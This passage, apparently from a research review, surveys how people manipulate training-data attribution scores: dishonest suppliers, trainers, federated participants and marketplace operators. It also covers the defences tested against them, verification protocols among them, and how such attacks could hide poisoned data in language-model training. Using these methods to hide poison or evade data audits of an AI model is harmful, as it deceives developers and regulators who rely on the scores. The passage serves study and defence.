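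On three standard datasets about income, credit risk and reoffending, Yadav and colleagues measured how much more often the second model gave a positive prediction to one group than to another. The attack widened this gap by up to 16 percentage points, while the second model's accuracy stayed about the same.

A supplier can change only their own examples and has to guess what the model and test set will look like. A trainer can see everything and change any example's score, but has to keep the model accurate. Recomputing the scores wouldn't reveal either fraud, because the formula would give the same scores for that data and model. A developer might catch the supplier by inspecting the data, but catching the trainer would require training another model honestly on the same data and comparing the two.

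### A participant in shared training

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied federated learning in which a server scores each participant by how much its updates improve the shared model. Most of their experiments used ten participants. A dishonest participant tries to raise its score by adding generated images of classes that its own data lacks, chosen so that its update points in the same direction as the model's overall progress. On CIFAR-10, this moved the lowest-ranked participant to second, fourth or sixth place, depending on the network.

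Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the shared model's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 points. In one case it rose by 7 points, so the generated images may have helped the model and the participant may have deserved some of the extra credit. In a test where the new attack moved the lowest-ranked participant to fourth place, versions of the Shadow and Outlier Attacks adapted to this setting moved it to sixth and eighth.

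### Defences

The defences tested against these attacks have mostly failed. Wang and colleagues tried training on cropped and distorted copies of the images as well as the originals. This reduced the Shadow Attack's effect on MNIST with logistic regression from 456% to 211%, but on CIFAR-10 the effect rose from 217% to 821%. Paying only for test examples that the model classified correctly left the share at two to eight times its original size. Gao and colleagues tested a filter that discards unusual updates. Its precision and recall were at most 2%, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten participants at random.

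Other work tries to stop the person who computes the scores from reporting false ones. Yadav and colleagues describe a check for an auditor who knows the model's parameters and can submit test examples as queries. Influence scores are proportional to the query's gradient, so if one query's gradient is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. Invented scores would almost certainly break this rule. However, the check needs about two queries per parameter, which is impractical for a large model. It would also miss someone who doubled all the scores of one favoured training example, because the doubled scores would still add up correctly.

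*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) studies scores like those of datamodels, which predict a model's output from the examples it trained on. Someone who pays data suppliers according to these scores could halve every score to halve the bill. A supplier with little computing power might train a few models on random subsets of the data and find that the scores predict the models' outputs with an error of 0.22. The supplier still couldn't detect the fraud without knowing that correct scores would have an error of, say, 0.022.

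Their protocol therefore also estimates the lowest error that any set of scores could reach, and rejects the payer's scores if their error exceeds that minimum by more than a tolerance ε. The payer does much of the computation, and the supplier spot-checks it. The number of models the supplier must train grows with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a cheating payer, even one with unlimited computing power, will very probably either have its scores rejected or deliver nearly optimal ones.

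"Nearly optimal" refers to the total error, so the payer could still favour one supplier. With random halves of the data, changing a single score by β adds β² to the error. If halving all the scores raised the error from 0.022 to 0.22, the squares of the correct scores must add up to about 0.8. If that total is spread evenly over 50,000 examples, each score is about 0.004. A tolerance of 0.01 would let the payer change one score by 0.1, which is 25 times its correct value. Preventing the payer from doubling one score would require a tolerance ε of about 0.000016, which makes 1/ε² about 4 billion.

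A marketplace operator could also cheat by moving money between suppliers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, imagine hospitals that sell patient data to a drug company for $1 million. The operator alters some scores to shift 5% of the payment from a small rural hospital to a large client. The hospitals can't check the scores because they can't see one another's records.

ZK-Value uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. The hospitals and the buyer first publish codes that commit them to their data. The operator must then prove that it calculated the scores from that data using the agreed formula. In tests on 12 datasets, producing a proof took seconds to minutes, and checking it took less than 4.6 seconds. ZK-Value would expose the operator's 5% shift, but a supplier could still alter examples before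 committing to them. Its scores measure how close training examples are to the buyer's test examples rather than their influence on a trained network.

Yadav and colleagues propose guarding against a dishonest trainer with similar proofs that the training itself was honest, or with a check that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, but they tested neither. The check would probably expose a model with scaled parameters, but it would also reject most honestly trained large networks, because their training stops before reaching a minimum.

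*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) calculates how far an influence score could move if the distribution of the training data changed by a limited amount. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the method could not guarantee the order of any pair of examples. The paper attributes this to directions in which the data varies little, where small changes have outsized effects on the scores.

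### Facts and poison

None of these attacks targets fact tracing or the search for poison, so conclusions about those uses are inferences. A website owner who wanted credit for a model's answers would be in a similar position to the dishonest supplier. The Outlier Attack would probably work less well against TrackStar or GAS, because both scale gradients to unit length. The Shadow Attack can also change a gradient's direction, so scaling shouldn't stop it. Few website owners could afford to pretrain stand-in models, but they might use an openly published one. Word matching looks easier to exploit, since a page can repeat the names in a question without stating the answer.

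Scores for language models can also shift without any attacker. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, slightly reworded or reformatted the same queries to make five versions, and used each version to select the top 5% of a set of fine-tuning data. With LESS on a model with 4 billion parameters, the average overlap implies that two selections shared about 57% of their examples. For one set of queries, they shared only about 31%. Using a single, more stable layer and adding text embeddings raised the average to about 65%. Someone who can choose how to word a query may therefore have some control over which examples score highest.

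These attacks mostly aim for high scores, whereas someone hiding poison wants a low one. Attackers who tried to lower their poison's GAS scores gained little in the tests described earlier. A dishonest trainer might do better, since the targeted attack already lowers some scores to raise others. Developers looking for poison in their own data have no reason to manipulate the scores, but a company that had to tell a regulator which data caused a harmful output might want to blame an outside supplier.

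Whether a trainer could do this with a large language model is unknown, because Yadav and colleagues tested only linear models, the largest with 206,000 parameters. Larger models probably offer more ways to reach the same accuracy, but searching through them would take far more computation. Exposing the fraud would also be harder, because two honest training runs can produce different scores. An auditor who retrained the model and got a different ranking couldn't conclude from that alone that the trainer had cheated.
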